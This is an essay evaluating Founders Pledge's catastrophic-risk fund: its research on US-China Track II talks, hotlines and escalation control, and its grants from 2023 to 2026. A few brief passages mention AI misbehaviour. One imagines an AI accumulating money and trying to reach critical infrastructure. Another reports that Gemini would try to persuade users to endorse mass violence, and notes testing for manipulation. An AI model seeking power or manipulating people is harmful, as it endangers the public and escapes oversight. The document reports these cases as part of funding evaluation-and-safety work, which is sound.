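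Ruhl doesn't rely heavily on the statistical evidence. A study of mediation by Tobias Böhmelt suggests that official talks are 1.2 times as effective when unofficial ones accompany them. Founders Pledge calls this weak evidence, because unofficial talks may simply be more common in conflicts that were easier to settle. Ruhl also declines to rely on psychological research showing that contact between groups is associated with less prejudice. Students who share a dormitory are very different from rival governments, whose interests may really conflict.

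More recently, in 2020, parts of the Chinese military feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Ruhl that Chinese officials raised the alarm through unofficial dialogues, and that the message reached the Pentagon's leaders, who used a military hotline to reassure their Chinese counterparts. The account of the dialogues rests on one anonymous interview, and nobody knows whether China would have acted on its fear.

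Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which Founders Pledge helped to fund, with helping to prepare the ground for official US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The governments did not follow up on those talks, but the unofficial group continued and contributed to a Brookings report on AI risks from non-state actors. This fits Ruhl's idea that Track II can both lead to official talks and outlast them, although holding a meeting is still several steps away from reducing the risk of war.

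### What half a million dollars would buy

In September 2023, Ruhl pitched nuclear work to donors in his *AMA* thread by saying that $500,000 would triple the number of unofficial US-China exchanges on strategic nuclear issues. When a reader asked whether this was a real opportunity, he explained that only one such dialogue existed and that starting another would cost roughly $250,000 a year. At that price, $500,000 would fund two more for about a year, bringing the total to three.

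The arithmetic is right, but the number sounds impressive mainly because the starting count was one. It doesn't measure how much the new dialogues would reduce the chance of war. They might bring in new people, or they might have the same experts repeat earlier discussions. Ruhl later listed "How many dialogues are enough?" among the questions he had not answered.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a US-China nuclear war is 0.1% a year and that it would kill a billion people. That is an expected million deaths a year. If the two new dialogues reduce the chance by one part in 10,000, they prevent 100 expected deaths a year at $5,000 each. If they reduce it by one part in a million, they prevent one expected death a year at $500,000. The number of dialogues triples in both cases, and no evidence from past talks is precise enough to distinguish them.

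On its 2026 programme page, Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists spend $1 million to $4 million a year on unofficial dialogues involving the United States, on any topic. Another $500,000 would raise this by an eighth to a half. Ruhl says a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, so the current total would pay for between 3 and 40 sessions a year. One donor can therefore change the size of the field. But the estimate leaves out government funding, and since Founders Pledge is already one of the largest donors, each grant it makes leaves the field a little less neglected.

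### Hotlines, and whether anyone answers

Correcting a mistaken belief through dialogue can take years. Hotlines are meant for crises, when leaders may have only minutes. In *Call Me, Maybe?*, Ruhl distinguishes three uses for them: calming a crisis before fighting starts, telling an enemy that an attack is limited, and agreeing to end a war.

He found little proof that hotlines work. The hotline messages from the 1967 Six-Day War are public, and Founders Pledge classed 86% of them as crisis management and about 5% as threats, but attempts to calm a crisis don't always succeed. Neither side is known to have used the Washington-Moscow line during the 1983 Able Archer scare, when NATO exercises alarmed the Soviet Union. India and Pakistan reportedly did not use theirs in March 2022 after India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan.

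The most dangerous pairs of rivals already have hotlines, so Ruhl saw little value in paying for new ones. He was more interested in making the existing links survive a war. As a rough illustration of the possible benefit, he assumed a 1% annual chance of nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war would escalate, raising the death toll from 1 million to 1 billion. If a sturdier hotline cut the chance of escalation from 20% to 19.98%, it would save about 0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million, or roughly 2,000 lives a year.

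The whole result depends on the assumed improvement of 0.02 percentage points. Ruhl also cites an evaluation in which about 10% of grants for speculative research were spectacular successes. A project with those odds would save 200 lives a year in expectation. He was not certain that hotlines reduce escalation, since leaders might be more cautious if they knew they could lose contact.

A reader named Quinn could see how an engineer might design a better system, but not how governments would come to install it. Ruhl suggested policy advocacy and Track II talks, and agreed that winning over governments was the crucial stage. Another reader pointed out that two governments may be refusing to talk to make a point, and that using the hotline would undermine that point. This reader thought it more useful for many officials at all levels to know their counterparts, which a donor can help to arrange.

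China is the hardest case for crisis hotlines. During the 2001 Hainan Island incident, when an American spy plane made an emergency landing in China, Chinese leaders did not answer repeated calls. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Beijing still rarely uses hotlines in a crisis. One possible reason, given in the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, is that Chinese defense scholars worry a reliable way to calm a crisis would encourage opponents to take more risks. If so, better equipment won't solve the problem. Ruhl sensibly recommended finding out why China doesn't answer before investing in sturdier lines.

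In June 2024, Ruhl (2024) nevertheless proposed another use for hotlines in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. He imagined an American autonomous weapon malfunctioning in the South China Sea. The United States would want to tell China quickly that the weapon's behaviour was unintended. He also imagined China learning that an AI system in a third country was accumulating money and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

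Ruhl suggested that the US and China could set up a dedicated hotline for AI incidents or agree to discuss them on their existing hotlines. He modeled the agreement on a 1971 US-Soviet accord on reporting nuclear accidents, and it could also require each side to give notice of major AI training runs. He admitted that China had ignored calls as recently as the 2023 spy balloon incident, but took this as a reason to work harder on building the habit of answering.

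Official policy has since moved in this direction. American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before a US-China summit in September 2026 (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026: *Before the first AI crisis*). The two countries were reported to have agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" by November (Berkowitz 2026: *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents (The Straits Times 2026: *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

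These plans make Ruhl's proposal look politically realistic, but they don't show that he influenced them. The channel will reduce risk only if both sides use it.

### Biological risks call for a different mix

In its October 2023 biological guide, Founders Pledge argues, as it does in the nuclear guide, that the worst cases do disproportionate harm and receive too little of the money. But the multipliers in the biological guide's summary do not include a focus on the great powers. Founders Pledge instead favours work that helps against many possible pathogens, since nobody knows which one will come next, and measures that also bring benefits soon enough to keep political support. It often puts prevention ahead of response, whereas in the nuclear guide it gives priority to limiting a war that has already begun.

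Many of the suggested projects are technical, such as better protective equipment, germicidal lights and genetic sequencing that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen. None of these requires an agreement between the United States and China.

Advocacy remains on the list, "with a few notable exceptions" where governments' interests are unlikely to match the donor's. Advocacy may also be harder than the Nunn-Lugar case suggests. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, told Founders Pledge that policymakers had "pandemic fatigue" and were tired of funding work on pandemics.

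Rivalry still matters in two ways. The guide recommends that donors prefer technologies that a rival can easily recognize as defensive, to avoid starting another security dilemma. In the Track II report, Ruhl points out that if one country makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, terrorists can order from a country that doesn't. International agreement makes screening more effective, but donors can do much useful work without such an agreement.

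### Barnes's four priorities for AI

Barnes's June 2024 AI guide spreads its attention more widely. He argued that companies were racing to build dangerous systems without enough caution, and that governments lacked the resources to stop them and were vulnerable to the companies' influence. His time on secondment to the UK government had convinced him that governments were not ready. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* matches each of his four priorities to a recommended organization:

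- **Global resilience:** the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.
- **Government capacity:** the Institute for Law and AI.
- **Coordination of major players:** the Effective Institutions Project.
- **Technical safety research:** FAR AI.

Only the third priority resembles the great-power argument, although the categories overlap, since FAR AI also hosts the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Barnes's account of the problem also weakens one of the premises of the great-power argument. Governments own nuclear arsenals, but private companies build the leading AI systems, so persuading a government helps only if it can control the companies.

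One commenter on the Founders Pledge post disputed the claim about racing. The commenter argued that developers would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, so if they behave recklessly, it is mainly because nobody can predict what widespread AI will do. In that case, the commenter said, donors should fund research into AI's effects, while a tax or regulation would make more sense if developers were pushing harm onto others. But developers may gain most of the profit while bearing only a tiny share of the deaths, and each may believe that a rival will go ahead anyway. Ignorance and bad incentives can both contribute to recklessness, and Barnes's four priorities address some of each.

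The same commenter doubted that humanity gets only one try at making powerful AI safe, because developers learn from many weaker systems first. They also doubted that an AI with its own goals would naturally seek power at people's expense, since humans usually get what they want through trade and the law. If these objections are right, an AI catastrophe is less likely and every AI grant is worth less, including one for US-China talks. Barnes's only reply in the thread was to a different reader, who had asked what he meant by "advanced AI". He said he effectively meant "transformative AI" and was deliberately loose about the definition.

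### Why a donor might fund something else

Talks achieve little if nobody in power hears about them. Ruhl accepts this, and Founders Pledge advises donors not to pay for dialogues that have no link to policymaking. Organizers should have a plan for passing on what they learn, such as private briefings. Checking whether they have the contacts they claim takes extensive networking, so the donor again relies on the fund managers' judgement.

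Talks can also do harm, for instance if a participant exaggerates a country's military strength and the other side arms in response. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy* recommends debriefing participants, asking for evidence and keeping governments informed. These precautions are sensible, but no one has measured how well they work.

A sceptic could add that the talks may be cheap because they are not worth much. A government that spends billions on nuclear weapons could easily find $250,000 for a dialogue that it expected to prevent a war. One answer, from Ruhl's account of the diplomatic subsidy, is that diplomats are busy with urgent matters and that talking to an enemy may be politically impossible. These constraints explain why governments might leave a valuable dialogue to donors, but they would equally explain why governments ignore the results. Donors can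 afford to try such a dialogue, but its low cost is not evidence that it will succeed.

Donors worried mainly about AI have the best reason to give elsewhere. Ruhl said in the *AMA* that he wouldn't argue for giving nuclear security more money than biosecurity or the risks from transformative technologies. Founders Pledge now calls great-power cooperation a "precondition" for managing such technologies safely, which is a stronger claim than anything in Barnes's four priorities.

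Even if cooperation between the great powers is necessary, that doesn't settle where the next dollar should go. Cooperation might depend almost entirely on the two presidents, while a technical safety project is short of money. An agreement to build AI safely would also be of little use if nobody knew how.

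## Choosing the grants and checking the results

After settling on a kind of work, the fund's managers still have to pick the organisations that will do it. Founders Pledge lists six things that they consider:

- counterfactual impact;
- whether a grant fills a funding gap;
- whether a political opening or other opportunity will soon pass;
- how strong the organisation is;
- whether they would be working with trusted partners;
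- how to avoid harm, including "information hazards", meaning true information that could help somebody cause a catastrophe.

Founders Pledge uses impact multipliers to identify a kind of problem, and then uses the six factors, which do not include the multipliers, to help choose a project within it. It gives no weights for the factors, which can conflict. For example, a strong organisation with trusted partners can often raise money from somebody else, in which case a grant has little counterfactual impact. A grant to a new group that nobody else will fund has more counterfactual impact, but it is harder to know whether the group is any good.

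Founders Pledge tells donors that the fund's managers normally review grants every quarter and can make urgent ones sooner. They take nothing from contributions for staff or overheads.

### The ten grants of 2025

Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* sorts the year's grants, which totaled $1,676,315, into three groups. The amounts below are rounded.

| Group | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
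|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Pacific Forum | $250,000 | A new dialogue among American, Chinese and Russian experts |
| Diplomacy | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $250,000 | Talks on AI among experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Diplomacy | INHR | $200,000 | US-China talks on advanced AI and its use in biology |
| Diplomacy | Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US-China talks on very advanced AI |
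| Diplomacy | Brookings-Hoover | $50,000 | Briefing US officials on the results of US-China AI talks |
| Diplomacy | Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Talks among nuclear experts from pairs of rival states |
| Research and journalism | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) and American Enterprise Institute (AEI) | $400,000 | Research and advocacy on ending a nuclear war |
| Research and journalism | Tarbell Center | $100,000 | About 14 stories on AI and one fellow's salary for a year |
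| Capacity | Institute for Progress | $150,000 | A government placement in AI and biosecurity |
| Capacity | Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control negotiators about advanced AI |

Diplomacy received about 55% of the money, research and journalism 30% and capacity 15%. These labels make the portfolio look slightly more focused on relations between the great powers than it is. The CNAS talks, for example, involve only one great power and three of its partners. Founders Pledge argues that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control much of the manufacturing behind advanced AI chips, so rules for AI need their cooperation. This is a sensible reason to fund the talks, but it concerns supply chains rather than great-power relations.

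The five grants for talks between rivals come to $680,000, or 40% of the total. With the CNS-AEI project included, 64% of the total closely fits the great-power argument.

Seven of the ten grants, with about 59% of the money, are mainly about AI. The fund's most detailed multipliers are for the size of a war and how neglected the work to limit it is. These multipliers come from the fund's nuclear research and don't support the seven AI grants. The case for those grants relies on Barnes's AI guide and the general claim that rivalry makes every risk worse.

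### From a research paper to a grant: ending a nuclear war

The CNS-AEI project follows the published research most closely. Ruhl had argued that donors neglect right-of-boom work, and the managers then designed a proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of CNS, who would work with Kori Schake of AEI. This is active grantmaking as the fund described it in 2022. The one-year project covers how enemies could communicate during a nuclear war, which was on Ruhl's list of neglected questions. It also covers ways to end a war, "dead hand" systems that would retaliate even if a country's leaders were dead, and how AI might affect negotiations.

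Founders Pledge later reported what the grant paid for but little about what it achieved. It wrote that the grant had funded "a community of thought leaders" to explore how a nuclear war might end in a negotiated peace. It names no finding from that work and no official who used one, though a one-year project funded in 2025 may not have had time to produce either.

Escalation control is also less neglected than when Ruhl surveyed the field and found a single $400,000 grant explicitly for research on it. Since then, Founders Pledge has directed $2.5 million to "Averting Armageddon" and $400,000 to CNS and AEI. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists another $680,000 for an Atlantic Council project on managing escalation and $650,000 for a New America project on whether deterrence can recover after it fails.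 If returns are logarithmic, which is the assumption behind the 30-fold multiplier for neglect, the next dollar for escalation control is now worth much less than it was in 2023. The new funding is a reason to recalculate the multiplier, and it may also be a success for the fund if Ruhl's work helped to attract it.

### Pacific Forum and the talks in Shanghai

Pacific Forum, a think tank in Hawaii, had run unofficial US-China talks on nuclear weapons for about two decades when the Trump administration withdrew its funding in 2019. In September 2023 the fund's managers advised outside donors to give Pacific Forum $200,000 to resume the talks. The group met in a Shanghai hotel the following March. Lack of money only partly explains the gap, because the pandemic would have prevented some meetings anyway.

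This is the fund's best-documented case, because Reuters interviewed two of the American delegates for a report that Dawn ran as *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024). About half a dozen Americans met Chinese scholars and analysts, including several former military officers. The Americans asked whether China might use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates said they were sure of winning without them. They also said China still had a policy of not using nuclear weapons first and did not want as many as the United States, but they would not discuss the details of China's growing arsenal.

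The meeting fits the early steps of Ruhl's account of how talks work. Well-connected people attended, and David Santoro, who organised the American side, said a confidential report for the US government was being prepared. It is unknown whether the later steps followed. Chinese delegates would have offered these reassurances whether or not they were true, and the Pentagon had said five months earlier that China would consider nuclear use if defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. The State Department said such talks could be "beneficial" but did not replace formal ones, which had stalled. William Alberque, an analyst who was not involved, thought it worth talking to China about nuclear arms "with absolutely no expectations". Santoro mentioned frustrations on both sides, though both wanted to continue, according to Businessworld's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5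 years, eyeing Taiwan*, which carried the same story.

The $200,000 helped bring about a meeting on a subject the two governments were barely discussing. Nobody has shown that the meeting changed either one's decisions.

The 2025 grant of $250,000 was for a new three-way dialogue that includes Russia. The claim of neglect is weaker here, since the Stimson Center's *The Trialogue* describes an existing series of unofficial meetings among American, Russian and Chinese experts. Pacific Forum's version focuses more on nuclear weapons, which may justify having both. Founders Pledge reports that its money contributed to the launch, but gives no meeting date or list of participants.

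More donors now fund two-way US-China talks as well. In December 2025, CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that promotes US-China exchanges, supported a dialogue in Beijing on nuclear deterrence and AI (CUSEF, 2025). The dialogue was the third in its series, and Inter Mediate helped to organise it. In December 2024, Carnegie Corporation of New York gave Pacific Forum two years of general support, partly for research behind its US-China talks (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Pacific Forum International*, 2024). With several donors involved, the fund can claim only part of the credit for whatever the talks achieve.

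The disagreements also remain. When Santoro spoke at the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) in January 2026, the discussion focused largely on how differently the two sides rank arms control, risk reduction and transparency, according to JIIA's *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026).

### Global Shield, and a $3 million grant that went elsewhere

Global Shield lobbies governments to prepare for all kinds of catastrophes. Six Founders Pledge members and the GCR Fund together gave it $550,000 to launch, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*. If all the money went out in 2023, the fund gave at most $322,170 of it, since that was the fund's total grantmaking that year according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*.

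Founders Pledge also lists an advised grant of $3 million in October 2023 as seed money to launch a different organisation. Yang names the recipient as the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which promotes safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and explains that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a larger nonprofit, had proposed creating it. The audited accounts in Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) are consistent with this, since they record £2.59 million, or about $3.2 million, going to the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2023.

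Global Shield has the most concrete policy results of the three cases. In September 2024 it held a summit where members of Congress and officials discussed how to carry out an existing law on managing catastrophic risks. It also worked with Congress to require a new review of the government's plans to keep functioning in a disaster. That requirement is progress, but its value depends on what officials do with the findings.

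Founders Pledge has described another result in two ways. In its account of 2024, it wrote that the RAND Corporation published an assessment of catastrophic risk after the summit. In a later appeal for donations, *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, it wrote that Global Shield drove congressional action "leading to" RAND's assessment. The earlier wording is safer because RAND staff were already at the summit, and RAND had probably begun such a large study before it.

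Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* lists two further grants totalling $2.32 million over two years. The small early grant of $550,000 may have made this much larger funding possible. Or Global Shield might have found a backer anyway, in which case the early grant mainly let it start sooner. Founders Pledge calls the funding gap "urgent", which supports the first explanation, but it has not said what Global Shield would have done without the money.

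### Whose money it was

The distinction between fund grants and advised grants matters because the advised grants used to be far larger. In 2023 the managers advised on $5.51 million of grants that outside donors paid for, 17 times what the fund itself gave. These included the $3 million for IBBIS and the $2,504,000 for the Carnegie Endowment's "Averting Armageddon". The fund's list dates the Carnegie grant to January 2024, while Yang dates it to 2023, when Founders Pledge committed the money.

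Founders Pledge sometimes fails to distinguish the fund's own grants from those paid for by other donors. Its donation appeal lists the $200,000 for Pacific Forum among "our grants" under the GCR Fund's name, although other donors provided the money. People deciding whether to contribute need to know what contributions to the fund have paid for, even though finding and vetting good projects for other donors is useful and possibly the managers' most valuable work.

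The same care is needed with the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders that pool their efforts. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, organised it and promised up to $4 million of an initial $10.2 million, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). Founders Pledge was a founding member. The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and the members chose 12 projects worth $5.44 million.

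Carnegie Corporation of New York names Founders Pledge as a supporter of only one of the 12 projects, Inter Mediate's $440,000 project. The fund gave about $40,000 of that, so its direct contribution was less than 1% of the round. Membership may still be worth far more than that if it lets a small fund influence larger ones, but outsiders can't tell how much Founders Pledge changed the choice of projects.

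### Money raised and money spent

By the end of 2025, donors had given the fund $10,926,221 and the managers had granted $3,573,260. The fund held $7,463,410 on 3 December 2025. Three quarters of the donations came in 2025. Founders Pledge refers to "strong funding in late 2025" and promises to spend the vast majority of the balance "in the coming quarters". The timing of these donations is a reasonable explanation for why the managers granted only a fifth of what they raised that year.

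Even so, at the 2025 rate the balance would last almost four and a half years. The managers ask whether a grant fills a funding gap, and a donor can ask the same about a gift to the fund. An extra dollar given in December 2025 would have done good soon only if the managers were about to make many more grants, or much larger ones. Some reserve is useful for emergencies, but Founders Pledge already has a separate fund for holding money back.

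The 2024 figures don't fit this series. Founders Pledge's page on that year lists $5.1 million in contributions to the fund and $2.1 million in grants to 12 organisations and projects. But subtracting the 2025 figures from the all-time totals leaves only about $2.7 million raised and $1.9 million granted in all years before 2025. The 2024 page may include money that members gave alongside the fund, as they did for Global Shield, but Founders Pledge does not explain the difference. The later figures are more reliable because contributions minus grants differ from the balance by only about $110,000, which Founders Pledge attributes to exchange rates and planned spending.

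The audited accounts don't settle the matter, because their statement of funds reports all restricted money on a single line. A third figure, $10.8 million for 2025, covers the whole programme, including the Patient Philanthropy Fund and members' direct gifts.

### What the managers report, and what they leave out

Founders Pledge's annual reports say that grantees held meetings, published research and launched organisations. They sometimes also report a policy step, as with Global Shield. There is also some evidence that others valued a project enough to pay for it. For example, Founders Pledge says the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, which it started with a $429,000 grant, has since attracted other funders.

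The descriptions of the ten 2025 grants don't link them back to the method. They include no numerical multiplier, forecast or comparison with a rejected alternative. Founders Pledge calls the INHR talks "one of the most cost-effective approaches" to their subject without giving a figure. Its database of grantees, *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, is even briefer. The entry for Pacific Forum has a short statement of purpose, and the entries for Global Shield and IBBIS are much the same. None of the three contains a multiplier, a prediction or a later evaluation. The managers may well have made such estimates privately, but donors can't check them.

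The reports also list no failed grants. A fund that makes hits-based grants should expect most of them to disappoint, so a donor who sees only promising projects can learn little about how well the managers choose.

Nobody can observe whether a grant prevented a war, but the managers could check their judgment better by publishing predictions about earlier results. Before giving Pacific Forum $250,000, they could have published how likely they thought it was that the three-way group would meet twice within 18 months, or that officials in two capitals would ask for a briefing. After a few dozen such predictions, donors could see whether the managers' confidence was justified. Founders Pledge knows these methods well, since its members gave $868,000 to forecasting research that included a tournament on existential risks.

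Other nuclear funders have published more about their grantmaking. The Hewlett Foundation published findings from an end-of-programme evaluation of its nuclear grants, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*, including the criticism that its goals were "broad and aspirational". The consortium released data on who applied in its first round and how it chose the winners.

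The fund has received little outside scrutiny. Giving What We Can stopped recommending it, citing its stricter rule about evaluators in its entry for the fund. The group had found nothing wrong with the fund, but it also hadn't examined the grants and found them good.

A 2023 donation election on the EA Forum is no more informative. Ruhl's candidate page on Giving What We Can closed with $0 raised towards a $50 target, but that figure counts only gifts made through the page, which doesn't show a voting result. Readers' detailed objections on the forum were to the fund's research, which contained numbers they could dispute.

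### The grants of 2026

In the first half of 2026 the managers turned towards testing AI systems. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million, of which $200,000 came from the Founders Pledge community and the rest from the fund:

- **FAR.AI, $500,000:** tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for a group working with the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI law.
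- **Apart Research, $200,000:** a short project to give the same office measurements of manipulation.
- **Future Matters, $301,600:** coordination among about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity.
- **Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $100,000:** polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI safety institutions.
- **EvalEval Coalition, $63,000:** a public dashboard for comparing test results.

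Timing was the main argument for the two European testing grants. On 2 August, the EU AI Office would gain powers to enforce the law, and Founders Pledge thought the office lacked the tests it needed. But Founders Pledge dates both grants to June, so the money had at most two months to make a difference before the deadline.

FAR.AI is also a hard case for the funding-gap test. It had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The argument that the grant made a difference is strong only if FAR.AI could not have moved some of that money to the European work.

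FAR.AI has the clearest measured result of any grantee here. In earlier tests, it found that Google's Gemini would, when asked, try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google cut the model's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. That happened before the grant, but it shows that funders can sometimes see whether AI testing changed anything, which they rarely can with unofficial diplomacy.

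None of the five grants brings together experts or officials from rival powers. Founders Pledge says that regulators lack capacity and that safety institutions are politically fragile, which is much closer to Barnes's case for strengthening governments than to Ruhl's case for calming their rivalries. It does not argue, as one could, that European rules bind American companies or that shared tests would give the United States and China something concrete to agree on.

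In October, the managers returned to some extent to the original thesis with three grants worth $250,000. They gave $100,000 for dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons, $70,000 to study a neutral centre for tracking objects in space, and $80,000 for exercises with Chinese and Russian themes on how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war. The exercises fit the thesis most closely. Together, the eight grants used about $1.2 million of the fund's own money, a sixth of what it had held the previous December. Nearly four fifths of the $1.2 million went to the AI work of the first half of the year.
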